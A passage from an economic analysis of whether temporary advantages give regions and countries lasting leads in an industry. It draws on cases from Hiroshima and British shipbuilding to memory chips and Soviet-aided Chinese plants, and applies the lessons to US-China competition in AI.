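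More recent work on Hiroshima shows that recovery alone does not prove that geography was responsible. Takeda and Yamagishi, in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that the city's internal layout, including its destroyed centre, recovered within five years. Their model explains this by strong agglomeration forces, but it also allows an outcome in which the centre never recovers. People may have rebuilt the old centre because each expected the others to do so, in which case history mattered through expectations of the kind Krugman describes. This evidence concerns districts within one city, where natural advantages differ less than they do between regions.

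### Where new technologies begin and where their jobs go

Unlike the studies above, which follow places, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) follow technologies in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*. They searched patents, job advertisements and companies' calls with investors for phrases linked to new technologies. Two American locations, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor, produced 56 percent of the technologies with the greatest economic impact, which were even more concentrated than patents in general.

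As a technology matures, employers in other places begin to hire people to work with it. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Hassan and colleagues estimated that this spread takes around 50 years. If 90 percent of the original concentration disappears over that period, λ is about −0.05 and the gap halves every 15 years. Sytsma's estimates for AI deployment, based on smartphones, imply that a gap would halve in two to eight years. The two sets of estimates measure different things. People can use a phone without any new skill, but a company that uses a new technology in production often has to hire staff who understand it.

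The think tank ITIF (2021), citing an early version of the study, reports that average pay in jobs that use a new technology falls by 15 percent within the technology's first decade, as less skilled occupations adopt it. Low-skill jobs move away from the technology's birthplace faster than high-skill jobs, so the pioneering places keep much of the best-paid work for decades, even after most of the jobs are elsewhere.

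For AI, this suggests that a lead in developing the technology could outlast a lead in using it. The evidence does not show that Silicon Valley keeps the best jobs because it was early, since it also has leading universities and plentiful venture capital to help it with each new technology. The figures also describe movement within the United States, where no national border, visa rule or export control separates one region from another.

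### What the lasting cases have in common

Where a temporary event had lasting effects, the activity usually benefited from scale or from having others nearby. Air hubs, factories and laboratories benefit in these ways much more than the Tennessee farms, where the gains disappeared. AI development is probably similar to laboratory research, at least where researchers learn by working together.

Competing sites also have to be fairly similar. Bleakley and Lin suggest this as one reason their results differ from those for Japan. The American Midwest and coastal South are flat, so a town could prosper almost anywhere along a river. In Japan, natural conditions vary much more from place to place. A short-lived event is more likely to decide between two sites of nearly equal quality than between a good one and a poor one. Likewise, an accident of timing should matter more between two countries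 with similar talent, capital and electricity than between one that has all three and one that has none.

Finally, people had time to build something new while the event lasted. Frankfurt had four decades to build up a hub, and French manufacturers had twelve years to build mills and learn to run them. The wartime research programme was shorter still, but it left behind trained people and new fields of work. The bombing of Japan destroyed a great deal in a few months but created no comparable new centres elsewhere, so the old cities did not have to displace established replacements. By this reasoning, the length of a delay to a country's AI industry matters less than what its rivals build in the meantime and whether the country can later build the same thing itself.

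None of these cases establishes lock-in, since they show only that activity stayed in place when nobody made an overwhelming effort to move it. Most of the studies also compare places within one country, where workers and firms move far more easily than between the United States and China.

The cases may also make persistence look more common than it is, because researchers tend to begin with places that survived. Suppose that half of the early centres still ahead lose their lead every 30 years. Of a hundred, about twelve would still be ahead after 90 years. A historian who studied only those twelve would find that every one had kept its early lead. Germany's air hub interests economists largely because it stayed in Frankfurt. Britain's shipyards and China's Soviet-aided factories also had early advantages but lost them.

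Bleakley and Lin avoid this problem in their main comparison by counting every point where a major river crosses the fall line, whether or not any record shows that people once traded there. Their sample therefore includes crossings where no town survived, which makes their study the most convincing evidence here that an early advantage can outlast its cause.

Selection can also affect the evidence against path dependence. Every city in Davis and Weinstein's first study had more than 30,000 inhabitants in 1925, and many had been important for centuries. Such cities had already proved to be good places to live and work. A cluster that has led a new industry for ten years has no such record, and might recover less well from a setback of the same size.

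## How leading clusters have lost their lead

Britain's shipyards built three-quarters of the world's ships in the 1890s but about a twentieth by the end of the 1960s, when three other countries built more. A negative λ alone cannot explain this reversal, because it only shrinks a lead towards zero. The follower needs some advantage of its own to overtake the leader, and according to one theory, that advantage comes from the leader's success.

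### When experience becomes a handicap

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models two countries, called Britain and America, that grow food equally well. In manufacturing, workers produce more as their country gains experience. Britain starts ahead, so it makes the manufactured goods and pays higher wages, while America grows food. As long as the technology stays the same, Britain keeps learning and America does not, so the productivity gap widens.

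Then a new technology arrives that will eventually be better than the old one, but it takes practice, and experience with the old methods does not help. British firms are so good at the old methods that switching would lower their output. American firms pay lower wages and have little experience to give up, so they may find the new technology profitable at once. They adopt it, learn, and overtake Britain if the technology improves enough. Brezis and colleagues suggest that this is why eighteenth-century Holland, already rich from shipping and banking, left cotton spinning to the poorer English.

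Suppose people spend 60 percent of their income on manufactured goods and 40 percent on food, and the two countries have equally many workers. If Britain makes all the goods and America grows all the food, British wages are 1.5 times American wages, say $150 a day compared with $100. A British worker makes 10 units a day with the old technology, so each unit costs $15 in wages. The table shows what a unit costs with the new technology, depending on how many units a beginner can make a day.

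| Units a beginner makes per day | Cost in Britain | Cost in America | Who adopts at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $25.00 | $16.67 | No one |
| 8 | $18.75 | $12.50 | America only |
| 11 | $13.64 | $9.09 | Both |

When an American worker can make 8 units, America enters the market and its workers begin to learn. If British productivity has stopped rising, wages in the two countries are equal once an American worker makes 10 units. At 15 units, America makes all the goods and its wages are 1.5 times Britain's.

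With 6 units, firms never adopt the new technology, however good it might have become. With 11, British firms also switch immediately. Their experience with the old technology no longer helps them, so the countries start level and either could win.

America succeeds only if British wages are far enough above its own. If people spent only 52 percent of their income on manufactures, British wages would be 8 percent higher, and a beginner would have to make at least 9.3 units for America to adopt the new technology. That technology must also look worse than the old one to experienced producers, or Britain will adopt it too. Experience with the old technology must be of little use in the new one, or Britain could start ahead. Finally, the new technology must end up substantially better than the old one, or America will never catch up.

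British firms could foresee all this and still not switch. In the model, one firm's experience benefits every firm in the country, so a firm that switched early would bear the losses while others learned from it, and each firm prefers to wait. A government could solve the problem by paying firms to adopt the new technology, if it could tell which technology to back.

### Inherited habits in Detroit, Akron and Boston

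Brezis and Krugman extended the argument to cities, where high rents as well as high wages can drive new industries away. Established clusters can also miss a new method because their firms all learned the business in the same few places.

The economist Steven Klepper traced America's early carmakers to the companies where their founders had worked. Detroit had few of the first carmakers, but it came to dominate the industry because Olds Motor Works and a handful of other successful companies there produced spin-offs, firms started by their former employees. Spin-offs usually settled near the parent company, and those with successful parent companies did better than other new firms. Detroit carmakers without this background did no better than carmakers elsewhere. Guido Buenstorf and Klepper found much the same in Akron, Ohio, the centre of American tyre-making.

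If Klepper is right, the Detroit and Akron clusters owed more to know-how passed from parent to spin-off than to Marshall's gains from proximity. Firms with common ancestors may also share weaknesses. In 1946 the French company Michelin introduced the radial tyre, which lasted much longer than ordinary tyres but required new machinery to make. Akron's companies were slow to switch, and by 1990 foreign companies had bought the tyre businesses of three of its four big producers. Detroit's carmakers similarly lost customers to Japanese companies that had found ways to build reliable cars with less labour. Klepper's evidence is about how the clusters grew, so shared ancestry is only a possible reason for their decline.

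In the 1970s, the electronics companies along Route 128, a highway around Boston, were serious rivals to Silicon Valley. Their main product was the minicomputer, a smaller and cheaper alternative to the mainframe. Workstations and personal computers displaced minicomputers in the 1980s, and Route 128 fell far behind. In her 1994 book *Regional Advantage*, AnnaLee Saxenian blamed the way its companies worked. Firms such as Digital Equipment Corporation did most things in-house, guarded information and expected employees to stay. In Silicon Valley, engineers changed jobs often and companies relied on specialised suppliers nearby, so someone was usually ready to try a new idea.

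Martin Kenney and Urs von Burg instead attributed the difference to what the regions made. Silicon Valley's semiconductors went into one new product after another, and each product created openings for new companies. Massachusetts's minicomputers created far fewer. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson gave a third explanation. California's courts refused to enforce contracts that barred employees from joining a competitor, while Massachusetts allowed them.

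Comparing only two regions can't show how much each factor mattered. Governments would want to know because they can change employment contract law much more easily than they can change business culture or choose the next successful product.

### China's million-rouble plants

In the 1950s, the Soviet Union helped China build 149 large factories, power stations and mines. It supplied more than half of the equipment, sent 20,000 experts and trained 80,000 Chinese students before the alliance collapsed in 1960. *Industrial clusters in the long run* (Heblich, Seror and colleagues, 2026) studies what became of the 98 counties with one of these "million-rouble plants" in or near them.

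A simple comparison with other counties could mislead, because planners did not choose the sites at random. They wanted to keep the plants safe from American bombers, so counties that fighters from Soviet or North Korean bases could protect had a better chance of getting one. That advantage disappeared after 1960, when the Soviet bases themselves became a threat. Heblich and colleagues paired each host county with a similar county that had no plant, and used this temporary difference in safety to estimate the plants' effects.

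By one estimate, the plants had made output per person in the host counties about 80 percent higher by 1982 than it would have been without them, but almost 20 percent lower by 2010. Over the same period, their estimated effect on the share of jobs in industry went from an increase of 22 percentage points to a decrease of 6 points.

Most of the plants were still doing well, but they produced only about 2 percent of their counties' output. The counties' other manufacturers were roughly a quarter less productive than similar firms in the comparison counties and applied for far fewer patents. They were also more likely to work in the same supply chains as the big plants. Heblich and colleagues think these firms could earn enough from a productive neighbour without innovating. Few other industries developed, and the people who might have started them often left. College-educated managers from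 host counties were 9 percentage points more likely to work in another province.

The evidence that the lead disappeared is stronger than the evidence that it reversed. Without the adjustment based on air bases, the host counties were 34 percent ahead of their pairs in 1982 and 10 percent ahead in 2010, and the later figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These figures imply a λ of about −0.04, which means the gap halved every 18 years. Only the adjusted figures show the host counties falling behind. The adjustment could partly reflect the boom on China's southern coast, far from the protected sites, but Heblich and colleagues still found a rise and fall when they left out the coastal provinces or the south.

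The places with an early lead also had decades of government support. Until the reforms of the 1980s, the state told people where to work and directed investment to the plants and the areas around them. The end of that support may therefore explain part of the later decline.

A researcher studying these counties in 1982 would have called the programme a success. Heblich and colleagues note that some studies with more favourable results, such as work on American wartime factories, mostly measured effects within 40 years of the investment.

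### Shipbuilding, from wood to Chinese steel

In shipbuilding, one lead long outlasted its cause, but several others did not last. North America dominated wooden shipbuilding in the mid-nineteenth century, but the switch to metal ships moved the industry to Britain, where iron was cheaper. *On the Persistence of Old Techniques* (Harley, 1973) describes how British builders were routinely making iron ships by the mid-1850s. North American yards kept building in wood for another thirty years. This resembles the leapfrogging model, except that the newcomer's advantage was cheap metal instead of cheap labour.

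Britain kept its lead in shipbuilding after 1890, even though its metal was no longer much cheaper. To find out whether the early start was responsible, Hanlon (2017), in *Dynamic Comparative Advantage in International Shipbuilding*, compared North American yards on the Atlantic coast, which competed with British builders, with yards on the Great Lakes, which were isolated from them. British competition made it much harder for the Atlantic yards to switch to metal. In the published version, *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Input Cost Advantages in Shipbuilding* (2020), Hanlon attributes Britain's lasting lead to its pools of skilled workers.

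This is among the best evidence that a temporary advantage can give one country a lasting lead over another, though even this lead was not fully permanent. Government protection and support kept some Atlantic yards in business. A large yard at Newport News, Virginia, had trouble finding workers who could build big metal ships. It solved the problem partly by hiring skilled immigrants, most of them from Britain, according to Hanlon's *Skilled Immigrants and American Industrialization* (2018).

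Lorenz (1990), in *Towards a Theory of British Economic Decline*, gives the following figures for Britain's share of the ships built worldwide.

| Period | Britain's share |
|---|---|
| 1892–1899 | 75% |
| 1900–1914 | About 60% |
| 1920–1929 | 45% |
| 1930–1939 | 35% |
| Start of the 1950s | 40% |
| End of the 1950s | 15% |
| End of the 1960s | About 5% |

Much of Britain's early decline in shipbuilding happened because other countries protected or subsidised their own industries. In unprotected markets, Britain still had 80 percent of exports in 1913. The First World War then gave the United States an opportunity, and in the second half of 1918 four American government yards built as much as the whole world had built in an average year before the war, according to Noahpinion's *Why can't the US build ships*. But the yards were not competitive, because their ships cost nearly three times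 as much as similar British ones, and Britain was dominant again soon after the war.

Britain lost its lead in shipbuilding for good in the 1950s. Its share of the export market was sixteen times Japan's around 1950, but by the early 1960s Japan's share was almost nine times Britain's. British shipbuilders had been the most productive in the world in 1900, but now needed 187 hours for work that took Japanese yards 70.

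Some historians blame complacent owners for the loss of the lead by Britain's shipyards, while others think the owners made sensible decisions in difficult circumstances. Lorenz emphasises how the yards organised work and managed labour, arguing that employers could not predict demand and that they and their workers did not trust each other enough to agree on new methods. If Lorenz is right, the skilled workforce that had kept Britain ahead was part of a system that later proved hard to change.

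Japan led shipbuilding until the 1980s, when South Korea began to overtake it, according to VoxChina's *Industrial Policy*. China followed in the 2000s. Vanderbilt University's *Liberty Yards* (2025) reports that China now builds roughly 200 times as much as the United States, which makes less than 1 percent of the world's ocean-going commercial ships. All three Asian countries paid lower wages than the leader they displaced. The leapfrogging model fits Japan best, because Japanese yards built up experience with welding large prefabricated sections while British yards kept using older methods. South Korea and China mostly learned the leaders' existing methods, with substantial government help.

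*Detection and Impact of Industrial Subsidies* (Kalouptsidi, 2014) used a model of the world shipbuilding market to estimate subsidies that governments do not disclose. It found that Chinese intervention had reduced shipyards' costs by 15 to 20 percent and shifted a great deal of production between countries.

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019), in *China's Industrial Policy*, modelled how shipyards around the world decided to open, invest, produce and close. In a later version of the study (2025), they conclude that China's shipbuilding policy earned low returns. It left China with too many small yards and idle capacity, and it pushed down ship prices worldwide. Subsidies for production and investment could make sense for a government that wanted market share, but subsidies for opening new yards were wasteful. The policy may also have helped Chinese exporters by making shipping cheaper.

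A determined government can gain leadership in an industry by spending enough, even when the spending is a poor investment. A leader may misjudge how safe its position is if it assumes its rivals will spend only what they can earn back.

### Faster turnover in memory chips

The lead in memory chips moved to a new country twice in about thirty years. Intel introduced the first commercially successful DRAM, the chip used as a computer's working memory, in 1970, and American companies dominated the business for the rest of the decade. Japanese companies overtook them in the early 1980s, Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985, and South Korean companies took the lead in the 1990s.

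In a 1994 paper, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied seven generations of these chips. Costs fell by about 20 percent each time a company doubled its total output, which gave early producers a large advantage. But in five of the seven generations, they found no sign that experience with the previous chip helped with the next one, so each new generation gave followers another chance. Companies also learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. This contradicts the leapfrogging model's assumption that experience stays within a country, and makes a national lead look even less secure.

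### Which industrial cities recovered

A city can recover from losing its main industry without getting that industry back. Boston lost its minicomputer industry and later became a leading centre of biotechnology. *The World's Rust Belts* (Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli, 2023) examines how common recovery is, using data on 1,993 cities in France, Germany, Britain, Italy, Japan and the United States. It tracks the cities from the year manufacturing employment peaked in their country until 2010. A city counts as a manufacturing hub if its share of jobs in manufacturing was in the top third for its country. A hub counts as recovered if its total employment then grew at least as fast as the national average.

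By this measure, 34 percent of the hubs recovered. The figure would probably have been closer to half if a manufacturing past made no difference. The recovery rate was highest in Germany, at 47 percent, and lowest in the United States, at 17 percent. Manufacturing employment peaked in 1970 in the United States but not until 1990 in Germany, so German hubs had only half as long to fall behind. Timing cannot fully explain the difference, because Britain's manufacturing employment also peaked in 1970 and its hubs recovered about as often as the six-country average.

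Hubs with more college graduates grew faster than others after manufacturing peaked, though not before. Because graduates might have moved to cities with good prospects, Gagliardi and colleagues relied on each city's distance from colleges that already existed 20 years before the peak. They estimate that an extra percentage point of graduates in the workforce raised employment growth by about 3 percentage points per decade. That effect is large, but one percentage point was also a large difference in education, since graduates made up only 4.3 percent of workers in the average city.

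Manufacturing cities with many graduates grew because other work replaced manufacturing, especially services that employ many educated people. The graduates did little to save the factories. Pittsburgh lost most of its steel industry, but its two research universities helped it attract medical research and technology companies. Detroit has been losing people for half a century.

Education does not keep a region ahead if the graduates leave. China's host counties had more college graduates than the comparison counties in Heblich and colleagues' study, but still fell behind.

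### How often leads reverse, and what could reverse one in AI

No one has tracked what happened to every early cluster, so the share that lose their lead is unknown. Famous declines and survivals are not a representative sample, but trade statistics cover both successes and failures. In *The Dynamics of Comparative Advantage*, Hanson, Lind and Muendler found that countries concentrate their exports in a few industries, but that unusually strong industries tend to drift back towards the average while others take their place. When they simulated trade policies aimed at particular industries, most of the effects disappeared within 10 to 20 years. If "most" means nine-tenths, λ is between about −0.23 and −0.12. This estimate is an average over many industries, including some that gain little from being clustered.

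The cases also show that a country can lead an industry for decades and then lose that lead quickly. Britain stayed ahead in shipbuilding for about sixty years after its metal stopped being cheap, then lost most of its export market in ten years. A country that has long led an industry may therefore have little warning before it falls behind.

Many improvements in AI would not give a follower the opening that the leapfrogging model describes. If a Chinese company publishes a cheaper way to train models, American companies can use it too, and they have more chips. American companies also keep much of what they learn to themselves, so they have more reason than firms in the leapfrogging model to accept early losses on a promising method.

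A leader is in more danger when it has no reason to try the new technology. American export controls give Chinese companies a reason to gain experience with domestic chips and the software that runs on them, even where these are worse than the American alternatives. American companies can buy better chips, so they will probably not gain that experience. If the Chinese technology eventually became superior and experience with American chips did little to help companies use it, China could overtake in much the way the model predicts. If it stayed inferior, Chinese companies would only have paid more for their computing.

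The leading American AI companies may also be vulnerable because they share habits. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the leading companies train broadly similar models on similar hardware. A very different approach could catch them all unprepared, as the radial tyre did the companies in Akron. But people who leave the AI companies still start new ones, often nearby, whereas China's host counties lost the ability to produce new companies this way. It would be a bad sign for Silicon Valley if its founders began to go elsewhere or if most of its start-ups came to depend on a few large laboratories.

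Governments could also use subsidies to enter the AI market, as China did in shipbuilding. Subsidies should work best where customers care mainly about price, such as when they need a model good enough for routine office work. They would work less well at the frontier if money could not replace the experience of the leading research teams.

How long a lead in AI lasts may depend most on how much experience carries over from one generation of the technology to the next. Little carried over between generations of memory chips, and the leading country changed twice within a working lifetime. An AI company can reuse its data, software and research staff when it trains a new model, so its experience probably carries over better, at least until the methods change.

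## From leading industries to lasting national power

Most of the evidence on clusters comes from comparing places within one country, so it may be a poor guide to how long a country stays ahead. Unlike Detroit, a national government can put a tariff on Japanese cars and can at least make it harder for engineers to take jobs elsewhere.

### What a border changes

When a region falls behind its neighbours, people leave, and the gap is largely in population. Few people can leave a country that falls behind, so its wages drop relative to wages abroad. Lower relative wages keep some of its industries competitive and may attract new ones, as in the leapfrogging model. A leading country is therefore less likely than a leading region to end up with a whole industry. But income gaps between countries can grow much larger, because workers cannot even them out by moving.

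Average income in seventeen countries, most of them in Western Europe, rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, according to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017). That is an average λ of about +0.006, so the gap doubled roughly every 110 years. The group kept its lead even after Britain stopped being its richest member.

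Governments of countries that are behind can also protect or subsidise an industry or copy foreign machines, and the government of a leading country can forbid its companies to sell to rivals. Britain tried to keep its skills and machines at home for more than a century.

### Britain's lead after 1760

Britain made only about 2 percent of the world's manufactured goods in the mid-eighteenth century. From the 1760s, its inventors and mechanics developed spinning machines, better steam engines and cheaper ways to make iron. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how Britain's share changed after that, though his early figures are rough.

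| Year | Britain's share of world manufacturing | American share | British output per person, relative to American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 1.8 times |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 1.8 times |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 3.0 times |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 2.3 times |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 1.4 times |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 0.9 times |

Parliament made it a crime in 1718 to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad, and by 1750 the penalty was £500 and a year in prison for each worker. In 1774 it banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen, and later extended the ban to other trades.

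Neither ban worked well. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, memorised the machinery and sailed for the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium around 1799, and his son's company became one of the largest machine makers in Europe. Parliament allowed skilled workers to emigrate in 1824 and lifted the last restrictions on exporting machines in 1843. By then, British machine makers were lobbying for the right to sell abroad.

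The bans may still have delayed Britain's rivals. Knowing how to build the machines was also not enough to compete with British mills. Juhász found that French spinners did best where war had kept British goods out.

Britain led in manufacturing per person for more than a century, but it was the world's largest manufacturer for less than forty years, because China made more until about 1860 and the United States overtook Britain before 1900. Britain's lead over the United States in output per person grew between 1800 and 1860, with a λ of about +0.01. It then shrank, with a λ of about −0.03, halving every 25 years until the United States went ahead. A British official in 1860 who extended the trend of the previous sixty years would have expected the lead to keep growing.

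Export bans on chips should be harder to evade than bans on spinning machines. Samuel Slater could rebuild spinning machines from memory with the help of local craftsmen, while a modern chip factory needs equipment from hundreds of specialised suppliers. A trained AI model is easier to steal than either technology because a thief can copy the whole file.

### Earlier arrival, lighter use

Slater needed less than two years to bring cotton spinning to Rhode Island, but most inventions took decades to reach most countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

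Comin and Mestieri distinguish this adoption lag from the intensity of use, which is how much of a technology a country ends up using relative to the size of its economy. Two countries may install their first telephones in the same year, yet one may always have half as many lines. Comin and Mestieri tell late adoption from low intensity by looking at how each country's use grows over time. Growth is usually fast at first and slower later, so a country that has few telephones but is still adding them quickly probably started late. If growth has already slowed, the country uses telephones less intensively.

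They applied this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Their trend lines imply the following figures for the seventeen Western countries (including Japan) and the rest of the world.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
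| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The gap in when technologies arrived almost disappeared, while the gap in how much they were used grew. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a growth model, the income gap between the two groups rose 2.9-fold from 1820 to 2000, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Late arrival explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and lower use explained the divergence in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use fell behind, and their measure would reflect any cause, from high taxes on equipment to a lack of roads for lorries.

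So a country can get AI almost as soon as it comes out and still fall behind in deployment. Sytsma's smartphone-based estimates may therefore understate how long a deployment gap in factories and offices would last. But the historical divergence is between rich countries and much poorer ones, so it is weaker evidence about the United States and China, which can both afford the equipment.

Recent digital technologies may have broken the pattern. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies. On average, developing economies used them 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies did, but the figure was 98 percent for 3G mobile networks and 135 percent for 4G. The 3G and 4G figures are weak evidence about production, because they count everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. A telephone company can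 also extend coverage without any other business changing how it works.

Not all recent technologies spread quickly. In the same data, fourth-generation mobile networks took an average of two years to reach countries, while solar power took 56. Differences between technologies explained about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries. Chatbots have spread more like mobile networks, since Fink and colleagues report that most traffic to generative AI came from outside the United States within a month of launch. Robots and data centres may spread more slowly, as solar power did.

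### Advantages that lasted for centuries

Some technological advantages seem to be much older than the Industrial Revolution. Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) recorded whether people in the territories of more than a hundred present-day countries used basic technologies, such as writing, wheeled vehicles and iron tools, in 1000 BC, around the year 0 and in AD 1500. Territories that were ahead at one date were usually ahead at the next, and technology in 1500 predicts income today.

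The prediction is much better when it accounts for where the ancestors of a country's present population lived. The United States then counts largely as an heir to European technology. This suggests that people carried the advantage with them, as Slater did, and that location mattered less.

Comin and colleagues think the advantage lasts because old technologies make new ones cheaper to adopt. Medieval clockmaking, for example, developed skills that mechanics later used to build precise factory machines. They also found that the advantage persisted within individual sectors after they removed each country's average, so good national institutions alone probably cannot explain it.

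Other researchers doubt how much comparisons over such long periods can prove. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, point out that neighbouring places resemble one another for many reasons. So a hundred countries may provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence, and a correlation may look more certain than it is. *Another, Simpler Look*, a reply to Comin and colleagues, compared up to eleven regions over as much as ten thousand years and found that the regions' ranking stayed stable only for limited periods.

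The Wilson Quarterly's *How Nations Get Ahead* reports that Comin and colleagues leave open whether the pattern will continue, because technology now spreads much faster. Even if they are right about the past, they describe an advantage that large regions held over many generations, which gives little reason to think that one country can keep a lead of a year or two over a rival with similar skills.

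### Dominating an industry or spreading a technology

Political scientists disagree about how technology makes a country powerful. The traditional view is that a state rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, known as leading sectors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers had become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". On this view, being first matters a great deal because the pioneer earns monopoly profits and can spend them on staying ahead.

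Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely. *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review of the book for the International Monetary Fund, summarizes the claim as leadership through broad adoption across many sectors rather than dominance in a few. On this view, the pioneer has no special advantage unless it is also good at adoption, and the benefits take decades to arrive.

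Ding studies the three industrial revolutions. In the first, mechanics' institutes and similar bodies trained many British workers to build and run machines, so mechanisation spread well beyond cotton. In the second, Germany had outstanding chemists and a strong chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. In the third, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, while computers spread faster through the American economy and helped productivity grow in the 1990s.

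Both theories can explain Britain's rise, since Britain both dominated the cotton industry and adopted machines widely. Germany and Japan are better tests because each led in important new industries but neither overtook the United States.

According to Ding, the successful countries all had a wide base of people with ordinary engineering skills. He also tests this statistically on a larger group of countries, comparing their training in software engineering with how widely they adopted computers. He concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, and that it would harm itself by turning away Chinese students who add to its supply of engineers.

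The historical test relies on very few cases, and the countries also differed in other ways, such as population. From 1870 to 1913, the population of the United States grew from about 40 million to 97 million, while Britain's grew from 31 million to 46 million. The American economy would have become much larger than Britain's even if American factories had been no better than British ones.

David Kang makes a similar point about Japan in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a 2025 roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues. He thinks Japan had too few people to match the American economy. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person reached about 85 percent of the American level, and its total output 71 percent. But he also puts Japan's population at about half of America's, which at 85 percent of the income per person would give only about 43 percent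 of the output. His income and output figures presumably use different ways of comparing prices. By the measure that gives 43 percent, Japan was never close to overtaking the United States, so its failure to do so is weaker evidence for either theory.

Drezner mainly objects that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea by counting how many fields mention a technology in their patents. This uncertainty is less of a problem for AI, which already has a wide range of uses, than it would have been for electricity in 1880.

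Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how to recognise a good system for spreading technology before it has succeeded. If the only proof of good training is that the technology spread, the theory explains very little. They also call for more attention to governments that block technologies at home, citing the Trump administration's opposition to renewable energy. Ding concedes that his book does not specify which institutions work best. He suggests that decentralised systems of research and training may respond faster when employers need new skills.

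If Ding is right, a country's ability to adopt technology belongs in the standing advantage s of the gap equation. That ability would produce a lasting lead even without an early start. A rule that delayed a model's release by three months would then matter little, but one that discouraged hospitals and factories from using AI for twenty years could do serious harm.

### How income becomes power

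A large economy does not always make a powerful state. Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy in 1870 was nearly twice as large as Britain's. But most of China's output went to feed its people, and Britain had already defeated China in two wars.

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in a 2018 article, *The Power of Nations*, that analysts should measure net resources, meaning what a state has left after it has paid for production, welfare and internal security. Governments do not publish such a figure, so he used a simple substitute:

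power index = total output × output per person

Britain's income per person was about six times China's in 1870, so its score on Beckley's index was roughly three times as high. Beckley compared the index with the outcomes of wars, disputes and long rivalries between great powers, and found that it matched them better than total output alone did.

Kang writes that China, with four times as many people as the United States, can catch up once its income per person is a quarter of the American level. The two economies would then be the same size, but China's power index would be only a quarter of America's. To match America's index, China would need half of America's income per person and an economy twice as large. Ding puts China's present output at about 65 percent of America's, which makes its index about a tenth of America's.

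The index also magnifies a lead from AI. If AI raised a country's output by 20 percent without changing its population, its index would rise by 44 percent. But a country that got richer by replacing workers would still have to support them, so part of the gain might go to welfare instead of power.

The measure is deliberately crude. It leaves out geography, allies and nuclear weapons, and a government may spend its surplus on pensions rather than on building national power. Sytsma likewise warns that his model tracks income gaps between two blocs, not military or geopolitical power, and excludes third countries.

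### Bottlenecks

A country can have power over others without a large economy or the best technology if it controls something they cannot replace. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence* describes how global networks for money, data and goods often run through a few central points. A state with legal authority over one of these points can collect information from it or cut an opponent off. In 2012, for example, European sanctions led SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to disconnect many Iranian banks.

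Several countries hold such points in the supply of AI. The Netherlands is not a leader in AI models, but the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* points out that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for advanced AI chips, depends on critical minerals from China. Chinese AI developers want Nvidia's chips, and the American and Chinese governments both use export controls to gain leverage. A country could lead in developing AI and still lose much of the benefit if another cut off its supplies.

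A country that controls a bottleneck may not be free to decide how to use it. In 2019, the Dutch government withheld a licence to ship ASML's most advanced machines to China after pressure from the US government. Some of the leverage therefore belonged to the United States, which was the Netherlands' main military ally and supplied parts for the machines.

When a country exploits a bottleneck, it also gives its customers a reason to find alternatives. China mined more than 95 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, when it restricted exports in 2010. By 2019 its share had fallen to about 60 percent because mines had opened or reopened elsewhere. But China kept most of the refining, which was harder to replace, and could still use it as leverage against the United States in the 2025 trade dispute. How long such leverage lasts depends on how long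 it takes to build a substitute, and that may have little to do with who leads in AI.

### Technologies without a lasting winner

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander says he thinks early leads in electricity, cars and computers hardly changed the balance of power. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates got rich, and some of their home towns became centres of industry, but other companies and countries caught up, and every developed country now has all three technologies. If AI is like these technologies, he sees little reason to treat a delay as a disaster.

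Alexander also distinguishes technologies that a country either has or lacks from those that come in degrees. A country without nuclear weapons in 1945 had no slightly worse version to use instead, whereas a country without stealth bombers still had ordinary bombers that were somewhat easier to detect. He expects AI to be more like stealth bombers, so that a country two years behind has slightly worse AI and can advance by copying. He allows that even a small lead could matter if a war broke out at the wrong moment.

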